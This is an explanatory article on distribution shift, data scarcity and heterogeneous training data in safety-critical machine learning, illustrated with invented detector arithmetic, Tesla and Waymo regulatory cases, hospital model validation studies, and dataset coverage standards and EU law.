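# Data augmentation and domain adaptation when training data are scarce or mixed: methods, evidence and safety

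## Training data, conditions of use, and the ways they can differ

Data augmentation and domain adaptation are machine-learning methods for building models when suitable training data are hard to get. Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples or with newly generated ones. Domain adaptation takes a model trained on labelled data from one setting and uses data from another setting, usually unlabelled, to make the model work there. Both methods are used because a model that does well on data resembling its training data can do much worse on other data, and in a car or a hospital the extra errors can injure people.

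### Fitting a function to examples

A learned function maps inputs to outputs in a way that a computer fits to examples, rather than by rules that a programmer writes by hand. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the right answer, called the label. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study of learned components in systems whose failure can cause harm, gives the example of a camera image with the label "pedestrian".

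Write x for an input, y for its label and h for a candidate function. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, and the simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Over n training examples the average loss is

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training is a search through a large family of functions for one that makes the average loss small. In a neural network, each setting of the network's internal numbers gives one function in the family, and training adjusts those numbers in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

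The user of the function cares instead about the expected loss on new examples, L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where the expectation is over p(x, y), the probability distribution that produces the examples. Nobody can observe L(h) directly, and the training average tends to underestimate it. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives an extreme case in which a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example makes no errors on the training set but usually makes some on new data.

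Developers therefore hold back a test set that they don't use for fitting. If a fixed function is tested on n examples, the probability that its test error differs from its true error by t or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that about 15,000 test examples give 95% confidence that the gap is no larger than one percentage point.

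All of this assumes that the examples, old and new, are independent draws from the same distribution. If the training examples depend on one another, Seldin notes, the average may approach the true error slowly or never. If the new data come from a different distribution, the average estimates the wrong quantity. Sometimes using the function changes the distribution, as when a forecast of network congestion leads operators to reroute traffic, which makes the forecast wrong. Dietterich (2025) concludes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that the error can be arbitrarily large if use concentrates on conditions that the training data cover poorly. A larger test set from the old distribution does not solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error on that distribution.

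### Domains and three kinds of shift

Researchers use "domain" to mean the setting that data come from, but they disagree on what the term covers. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) found several definitions. Some researchers mean the space of possible inputs and the distribution p(x) over it. Others add a labelling function, which gives each input one correct label, and others mean a labelled sample from the joint distribution p(x, y).

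A domain is best defined as a setting, such as a hospital, a city or a camera type, together with the joint distribution p(x, y) of the data it produces. As *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues, a labelling function leaves no room for label noise or hidden causes, and both are common. In fog, for example, two annotators can disagree about whether a grey smudge is a person, and a probability describes that image better than a yes or a no.

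The source domain, with distribution p_S(x, y), supplies the labelled training data. The target domain, with distribution p_T(x, y), is where the learned function will be used. Distribution shift means any difference between the two distributions, and without some limit on that difference, it is impossible to learn a reliable function. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a contrived example in which the pictures stay the same but the correct labels for cats and dogs are swapped in the target domain, so the pictures alone can't reveal the change.

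The usual way to classify shifts starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) names each kind of shift after the factor that changes while the other stays fixed.

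Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs might be trained only on photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives as the standard case a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. It also lists other causes, including a camera that has begun to blur, more fog than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

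Label shift is a change in how common each label is, so p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. Flu causes much the same symptoms in summer and winter, but far more patients have it in winter. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu in summer, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If 30% have flu in winter, the probability rises to about 77%. A function fitted to the summer records will therefore underestimate the probability of flu in winter. Hodge and colleagues also count the appearance of a new class as label shift. This case is harder because no training example has the new label.

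Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for a given input, so p_S(y | x) ≠ p_T(y | x), while p(x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a soft drink, which has different names in different parts of the United States. Criteria for diagnosing mental illness also change over time.

The distinction matters in practice because unlabelled data reveal some kinds of shift but not others. Someone with unlabelled images from the target city can see that they are darker than the training images, but cannot tell from them that the new city counts a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and the old one did not. For a severe concept shift, the textbook offers little beyond collecting new labels and training again. Different kinds of shift also tend to occur together. A diagnostic model that moves to another hospital may encounter a different scanner, a sicker population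 and doctors who use a different threshold for a diagnosis, all at once.

### Scarce data and heterogeneous data

Two defects in the training data can leave a function unready for its target domain. The first is scarcity, which means too few examples, either overall or of some condition that matters. A shortage of one condition is easy to overlook, since even a set of a million images may include none with fog. Hodge and colleagues give the usual reasons for scarcity: some situations are too expensive or dangerous to record, and others happen too seldom. Scarcity also weakens testing. If 5% of 15,000 test examples show a rare condition, only 750 examples test performance in it, and by Hoeffding's inequality the one-point margin of error for the whole set grows to about 4.5 points for that condition.

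Heterogeneous data are plentiful, but they come from sources that differ in population, equipment, format or labelling rules. Dietterich describes it as normal in machine learning for developers to gather data from as many sources as they can, often data first collected for another purpose. The danger is greatest when an example's source is correlated with its label. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without any information about the disease, and collecting more samples from the same two groups would not have fixed this.

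Adding data to fix a shortage can leave a training set mixed. If a team short of night images borrows some from another company, those images may come from a different camera and be labeled under different rules about who counts as a pedestrian.

### A pedestrian detector in fog and darkness

A change in conditions can by itself make a model much less accurate. In an imaginary example with invented numbers, developers train a pedestrian detector mostly on clear daytime images, and a car maker uses it in a city with fog and long nights. The detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear daylight and 20% in darkness or fog.

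| Condition | Miss rate | Share of pedestrians in the training data | Share of pedestrians in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2% | 95% | 60% |
| Darkness or fog | 20% | 5% | 40% |

The overall miss rate is the average of the two rates, with each condition weighted by its share:

Training mix: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1.0% = 2.9%

Mix in use: 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 1.2% + 8.0% = 9.2%

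The miss rate more than triples although the function has not changed. Out of every 10,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 290 in the training mix and 920 in the city, and 800 of those 920 are in darkness or fog. A held-out test set with the training mix would correctly show a miss rate of 2.9% but would not reveal the 9.2% rate in the city.

In the terms above, this is a covariate shift, because dark images become common but a person in the dark is still labelled a person. The arithmetic also rests on the optimistic assumption that the city's nights resemble the few in the training data. If the street lamps or fog differ, the 20% may be too low.

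The detector does poorly in the dark partly because training aims to lower the average error. Halving the miss rate in darkness or fog, from 20% to 10%, would lower the training average by half a percentage point, and so would trimming the daytime rate from 2% to about 1.5%. In the city, the first improvement would lower the average miss rate by 4 points and the second by about 0.3. The National Academies describe the general pattern: statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error by accepting worse results on rare cases, so errors increase when those cases become common. Part of the 20% miss rate may have nothing to do with data, however, because darkness and fog degrade the image and training cannot restore what the camera did not record.

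### Severity, and the possible responses

A miss rate counts errors but doesn't measure how severe the resulting harm is, and safety depends on both. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Elsewhere they use the simplest such function, the product of harm and probability. Under their definition, a system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that context, though some risk always remains.

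Ordinary training ignores the severity of mistakes because the 0-or-1 loss counts them all equally. Seldin illustrates the problem with a fire alarm. A missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner visit from the fire brigade. One missed fire therefore costs as much as 1,500 false alarms, so calling the brigade is worthwhile once the probability of fire passes about 1 in 1,500. An alarm that minimised the number of errors would not sound until fire was more likely than not.

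For the detector, let c stand for a condition, p(c) for its share of the pedestrians, e(c) for the miss rate and s(c) for the average harm that follows a miss. The risk per pedestrian is then

R = Σ p(c) × e(c) × s(c)

with the sum running over the conditions. Suppose that a miss in darkness or fog does three times the harm of a miss by day, because a human driver is less likely to notice the person in time. Counting a daytime miss as one unit of harm, the risk is 0.019 + 0.030 = 0.049 in the training mix and 0.012 + 0.240 = 0.252 in the city. The number of misses rose by a factor of about three, and the risk rises by a factor of about five.

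The formula is a simplification, because a miss in one image need not lead to a collision. The car may also have radar, and it will take another image a fraction of a second later. Safety engineers rely on such safeguards because no learned component comes near their targets alone. The National Academies contrast an image classifier that is right 97.0% of the time with a common requirement of one error in a billion.

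Developers who find a gap like the detector's have three ways to improve the function. They can make more examples of the missing conditions by altering the images they have or generating new ones. They can combine sources by adding night and fog images from other cities, cameras or companies. They can also adapt the model to the target city using unlabelled images from its streets.

All three are meant to lower e(c) where it is high. A fourth option is to keep the function unchanged and narrow the conditions of use, which brings p(c) for darkness and fog close to zero. Engineers state these limits in advance as the system's operating domain. Hodge and colleagues write that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside it. The National Academies give the example of a driving system that works only on freeways, during the day and in good weather.

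Limiting the detector to clear daylight would bring its miss rate back to 2%, but would leave a human driver to spot 40% of the pedestrians. It would also require a reliable way to recognise fog and darkness, and if that check is itself a learned component, it will make errors too. Suppose it fails to block one in ten of the encounters it should block. For every 10,000 pedestrians in the city, the detector would then operate on 6,000 in clear daylight and 400 in darkness or fog, and it would miss 200 of these 6,400, or 3.1%.

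## What has happened when conditions of use differed from the training data

The pedestrian detector and its city are invented, but regulators and hospital researchers have documented real systems that failed under certain conditions. Some of these accounts reveal more about causes than others. Researchers who test a medical model often know where its training data came from. A car company's recall report describes the failure and the repair but not the training data, so a reader can only infer that a shortage of examples contributed.

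### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that drives the car using only cameras, while the person at the wheel is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

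NHTSA's inquiry came to centre on what Tesla calls the degradation detection system, the part of FSD that is meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry on 18 March 2026, traces the system to mid-2021, when Tesla began to give up radar and rely only on cameras. By 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

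Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also thinks the crash count may be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes.

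The inquiry is now an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a step NHTSA must take before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). In July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. It later extended the deadline to 23 September for one request, about changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking (NHTSA, 2026). By early December 2026 NHTSA had apparently neither sought a recall nor closed the inquiry.

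NHTSA's evidence shows a way FSD fails, but not how often. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require the distance the cars drove with FSD in fog, glare and dust, and a comparison with human drivers would require the distance people drove in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage broken down by visibility.

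### Waymo's recalls over floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Next Web reported that the water swept it into a creek.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because it owns them all, it could apply an interim remedy the same day. The remedy narrowed the operating domain, using weather-related controls and altered maps to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall report mentions no change to how a car responds once it has detected water. NHTSA (2026) noted that there was still no final remedy and required Waymo to describe one in an amended report.

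In May the restrictions failed to prevent another incident, in Atlanta. The Next Web reported that the storm flooded roads before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood warning. If Waymo's controls depended on such warnings, they would have taken effect too late. Waymo then suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, according to SFist (2026).

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some of its cars drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them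 more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo resumed freeway rides on 25 June.

Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later they entered coned-off lanes three more times, according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

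California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In one of the events behind the ban, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

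Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and on 19 November filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The interim remedy is again to keep the cars off freeways while the company works on a permanent one. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It filed a second recall the same day, this one after a collision. The car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the repair for the second recall on 6 November.

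The June software may still have helped. The fleet grew between the two freeway recalls, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars entered closures at a lower rate without knowing how many freeway miles they drove or, better, how many closures they passed. Waymo also states that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That can be true even if the cars have a high error rate at freeway closures, because closures make up a small share of the driving and have little effect on the average.

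### Pneumonia and sepsis models in new hospitals

Two older medical studies directly measured the effect of a change of setting. Both report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on held-out images from the same institutions and on images from other institutions, including Indiana University. The three collections held 158,323 images. A network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there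 and 0.717 at the NIH. One trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Performance was significantly worse on outside images in three of five such comparisons.

The largest gap appeared when the researchers trained a network on images from both institutions. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two and only 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% at the NIH, so the network could raise its AUC considerably by recognising which hospital an image came from. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. These were research models and harmed no patients, but a hospital that relied on the 0.931 figure would have expected much more accurate diagnoses than the network would have given.

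Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. The model was already in use at hundreds of US hospitals, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

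Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospital stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases, about two thirds, and roughly seven of every eight flagged stays were false alarms. The study compared scores with records and did not measure injuries. The risk is that staff trust a low score, or get so many false alerts that they stop reading them. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

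Part of the gap may have come from the way the model was scored. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, evaluated it again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The AUC was about 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but about 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Both calculations used the same model at the same hospital, so a change of setting cannot explain the difference. Late in a stay, the record contains signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as the tests they have ordered, and a model can score well by using them. A developer who counts late predictions can therefore report a higher AUC than a hospital that counts only early ones, even if their patients are alike.

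### How far a shortage of data explains these failures

Among these cases, the X-ray networks provide good evidence of gaps in training data, because the researchers chose the training sets themselves and could compare results across hospitals. However, the hospitals also differed in equipment, in patients and in how they produced their labels, and the drop in AUC does not show how much each difference contributed.

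The Waymo flood is a poor example of a mismatch between training data and conditions of use. The car detected the water, so its perception worked at least in part, and the failure lay in what it did next. The Next Web attributes this to the lack of a rule to stop for water in the car's path, but the cause field in NHTSA's published recall report is blank. The report also doesn't show whether that part of the software was written by hand or learned from data. More pictures of floods would not have helped if it was written by hand, but if it was learned, it may have had too few floods to learn from.

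For the construction zones, Waymo's July recall report gives two causes joined by "and/or": the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it did not recognise the zone. Only a failure to recognise the zone suggests missing training examples, and even that is ambiguous, because the vehicles may not have received notice of a temporary closure. Waymo's June remedy addressed all of these possibilities at once, through software changes, better advance identification of planned construction zones and more help from remote staff, so it reveals little about the cause.

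For Tesla, NHTSA has asked for much of the evidence that could separate the explanations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the July letter to the company, concerns two versions of a component called Vision Failsafe. For each, it asks how many examples in the training, validation and test sets show fog, glare or airborne dust. A very low number would support the idea of a data gap. The letter also pursues several other explanations:

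- **Missing sensors.** NHTSA wants the distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".
- **The alarm threshold.** An alarm that goes off at the slightest haze annoys drivers, and one tuned to avoid that will miss more real fog. The letter asks for counts of correct and false alarms, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false detections.
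- **The warning itself.** In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver could overlook such a warning even if the software raised it in time.
- **Supervision.** NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that it was their job to intervene. NHTSA (2025) had already objected that Tesla's messages implied the car could drive safely without constant monitoring.

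Showing people the recorded camera images is a first step in telling a sensor problem from a data problem. If they can see the stopped car in the glare, the camera captured enough detail and the model failed to use it, so training on similar images might help. If the image is too washed out for anyone to see anything, the remedy has to be another sensor, a lower speed or a handover to the driver. A stronger test is to retrain the same model with fog images added and nothing else changed, then run it on the recorded crashes. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla has published such a test for these nine.

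The letter also defines reduced visibility as conditions that a car cannot clear for itself, which excludes ordinary darkness because headlights can deal with it. The inquiry is therefore much more relevant to the invented detector's use in fog than to its use during long nights.

### Three routes from shift to harm

A change in conditions can lead to harm if the output is wrong, if it is wrong and given with high confidence, or if the change goes undetected. These problems often occur together, but they need different fixes.

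Most detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no. Suppose the pedestrian detector estimates the probability that a person is in the road. The car brakes if the score is at least 0.5, slows down and looks again if it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and otherwise drives on. In the city, the detector misses 800 of the 4,000 pedestrians it meets in darkness or fog, meaning it gives them a score below 0.5. To compare two versions of the detector with this miss rate, suppose that slowing down lets the car find four in five of the pedestrians who score between 0.1 and 0.5.

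| | Missed with a score of 0.1 to 0.5 | Missed with a score below 0.1 | Still missed after slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often unsure | 500 | 300 | 100 + 300 = 400 |
| Usually confident | 100 | 700 | 20 + 700 = 720 |

Both versions have a miss rate of 20%, but the confident one leaves almost twice as many people undetected, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

A learned function can give a wrong answer with high confidence because its score doesn't measure how familiar an input is. A typical network for detecting people adds up evidence into a number z and converts it to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training lowers z for images of empty road, and z may also be low for a person in fog because the faded outline resembles empty road. If z is −4, the score is about 0.02, and the formula doesn't adjust it for the unfamiliar image.

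Confidence can also be wrong when no single input looks strange. In the made-up flu example from the previous section, a function fitted to summer records gives a feverish patient a 30% chance of flu, when the right figure in winter is 77%. Each winter patient resembles some summer patient, so inspecting patients one at a time would not reveal the change. It shows only in the proportion of patients with a fever, which rises from 13.5% in summer to 31% in winter.

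Public records don't show whether the cars' systems in these cases had high confidence in their errors. The recall reports contain no confidence scores, and NHTSA is still asking Tesla what confidence value triggers an alert. The sepsis model gave low scores to most patients who developed sepsis, but a low score is a confident error only if staff take it as reassurance.

NHTSA alleges that Tesla's degradation detection system failed to detect changes in conditions. Such a failure matters even when most individual outputs are right, because the driver isn't told that the system is operating outside the conditions in which it is reliable. It also removes a safeguard against the system's other errors. In the previous section's example, a check for fog and darkness let through 400 encounters that it should have blocked, and the overall miss rate was 3.1%.

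That calculation treated the two failures as independent. If the check uses the same camera as the detector, it may fail in the same scenes where the detector performs worst. Suppose the detector misses 60% of the 400 people in darkness or fog instead of 20%. It then misses 240 of them and 120 people in clear daylight, a total of 360 out of 6,400, or 5.6%, although the check still stops nine encounters in ten.

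The additional Tesla crashes fit this pattern but are weak evidence for it. In those crashes, FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead, and the warning also failed or came too late. When either the detector or the warning worked, there was often no crash to investigate, so a list of crashes will show the two failing together even if the failures are unrelated. To find out how closely the failures are linked, investigators would also need records of the foggy drives that ended safely.

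## Describing the conditions of use and finding what the data lack

NHTSA asked Tesla how many of its training and test examples show fog, glare or dust. Developers can count these examples before a car goes on sale to assess what engineers call coverage. *SCOUT* (2025), which presents a tool for checking coverage, defines it as the degree to which a dataset includes the environmental conditions, behaviours and hazards of the operating domain. Exposing a system to every possible event is impractical, so developers have to decide which conditions to count and how much each one matters.

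### From a list of conditions to a list of gaps

Developers start by listing the conditions that could change the input, the right answer or the harm from a mistake. For a car, these include weather, light, type of road and the position of the camera. For a diagnostic model, they include the scanner, the hospital, the patients' ages and how common the disease is. Developers then divide each condition into levels, preferably with measurable limits. "Visibility below 200 metres" works better than "thick fog", because people disagree about what counts as thick.

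*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) argues that the description of a driving dataset should cover what the vehicle can do and which scenarios occur, as well as the surroundings. It considers taking weather data from Open-Meteo and road data from OpenStreetMap, but warns that these outside sources may be less accurate than the recordings. For example, a weather service may report fog across a district when the street in the video was clear.

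Next, developers cross the levels so that each combination forms a cell. They weight each cell by multiplying its exposure, or how often it occurs in use, by the severity of an error there. Then they count the examples in each cell and mark a gap wherever the count is too low for the weight.

Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector have 100,000 labelled pedestrians and consider only light and fog, with two levels each. The 5% of their data from "darkness or fog" splits into three cells, which are darkness without fog, fog in daylight, and darkness with fog. As before, a miss in any of these does three times the harm of a miss on a clear day. The team judges that 18,000 well-distributed examples would be enough and divides them among the cells in proportion to weight.

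| Cell | Exposure | Severity | Share of total weight | Examples wanted | Examples available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 60% | 1 | 33.3% | 6,000 | 95,000 | none |
| Clear night | 25% | 3 | 41.7% | 7,500 | 4,600 | 2,900 |
| Foggy day | 10% | 3 | 16.7% | 3,000 | 380 | 2,620 |
| Foggy night | 5% | 3 | 8.3% | 1,500 | 20 | 1,480 |

Clear nights have the largest shortfall, but the team already has 61% of the examples it wants for them, compared with only about 1% for foggy nights. The first few hundred examples of a condition usually help more than later ones, so the team might well start with foggy nights, even though they carry the lowest weight.

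The figure of 18,000 is a judgement, and no formula gives it in advance. Developers can check it by training on growing fractions of the data and seeing whether the error in each cell is still falling. The number of test examples each cell needs is a separate calculation.

Raw counts can also overstate coverage. The 380 pedestrians on foggy days might be a dozen people filmed by one car for a minute, so it is safer to count separate scenes than images. The labels within each cell also need counting. Guidance from the University of York treats a set of animal photographs as incomplete if the background is correlated with the type of animal. Similarly, if every foggy image in the training set contained a person, the detector could learn to treat fog as evidence of a person.

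Someone also has to sort the images into cells, and tagging a million of them by hand is expensive. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) automates part of this for pedestrian detection. It tags low light, blur and glare from image statistics, and uses an existing detector to find crowds, distant pedestrians and people whom vehicles may be hiding. This detector may overlook the same people as the one under test, which would make a difficult cell look emptier than it is. The protocol therefore uses these tags only to choose images, and measures performance against human annotations. When a cell still has too few examples, the protocol reports the result with a warning that the evidence is weak.

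### Too many cells, and conditions that nobody listed

Four cells are easy to fill, but each added condition multiplies the number of cells by its number of levels. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) list six conditions for a road-sign detector, to which they apply AMLAS, a method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough to use. Rain, fog and the angle of glare have four levels each. Ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it have three each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 cells, and 100,000 images spread evenly over them would leave about 58 in each. Ten further conditions with three levels each would raise the number of cells to about 102 million.

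Some combinations cannot occur, and Paterson and colleagues require examples only of the viable ones. Developers can also merge levels that affect the function in the same way. They can reduce the number of required examples much further by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. The six conditions have only 183 such pairs, and one image covers 15 of them. However, a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as fog, darkness and the glare of oncoming headlights, can go unnoticed even when the data include every pair.

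Even a fine grid reveals gaps only in the conditions on its list. According to *What Did I Learn?* (2025), De Gelder and colleagues therefore measure both the share of the operating domain that the recorded scenarios cover and the share of the recorded driving that fits the catalogue of scenarios. If 3% of the detector's images fit none of the grid's four cells because they show snow or smoke, the list is too short, and counting images within the cells would not have revealed this. The second measure can reveal a missing condition only if someone has recorded it at least once.

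Adding data to fill one gap can change the balance of the rest of the dataset. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses simulated near-collisions between aircraft and follows objectives set by EASA, the European aviation safety agency. It first checks whether the data reflect the distribution of conditions in the operating domain, and adds data until they do. It then checks whether the necessary combinations of conditions are present. This check comes second because adding data afterward would change the mix of combinations and invalidate the result.

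### What standards and the law require of training data

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains how the specification treats a dataset as a safety-critical part of the car, with its own life cycle. Developers write requirements for the data, design and build the dataset, verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it while the car is in use. Each safety requirement and each part of the operating domain should lead to a requirement for the data.

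The specification names nine properties of a safe dataset, including accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give the example of a dataset that is incomplete because it has no night images, although the car is supposed to work at night. Independence fails when neighbouring frames of one video are split between the training and test sets. The specification also recommends safety analyses of the data. In one, engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset and ask what would follow, which can reveal gaps such as a lack of images of pedestrians at night.

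The paper's sample requirements show why a requirement needs to name the cells to be covered as well as the total number of images. One sets a minimum of 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated rightly fails, but 10,000 annotated images of sunny streets would pass. Another allows only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. That makes annotation more reliable, but it could leave a detector without examples of people stepping out from behind a van.

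AMLAS comes closer to that. It has six stages, which together produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. At the data stage, developers set requirements for four properties:

- **Relevance:** the data resemble what the system will meet. Photographs from Germany may contain signs that do not exist on British roads.
- **Completeness:** the data include the conditions in the operating domain, for every class.
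- **Accuracy:** errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within set limits.
- **Balance:** each class has enough examples.

In the road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues remove the irrelevant German signs, find too few images with heavy rain, and add synthetic ones. This provides enough heavy-rain images, but it doesn't show whether synthetic rain affects a detector the way real rain does. They also ask for equal numbers of each sign, although missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous than missing a car park sign. Weighting signs by how severe the consequences of missing them are would lead to a different mix.

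Some of this will become law in the European Union. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* covers data for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as error-free and complete as possible for the intended purpose. They must take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system. Developers must also identify data gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to deal with them.

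The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties by amending the Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the existing safety laws listed in Annex I. The later date applies to a diagnostic model that needs outside approval as a medical device. Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

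Cars are in Section B of Annex I, and the amended Act does not apply Article 10 directly to products in that section. Instead, as the European Commission's *Article 109* sets out, future EU vehicle rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Article 10 would therefore affect the makers of the pedestrian detector only through those vehicle rules.

The article also doesn't specify how many foggy nights a dataset must include to be "sufficiently representative". Technical standards should make the duty more precise, and a developer who follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management,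 and were still working on the rest.
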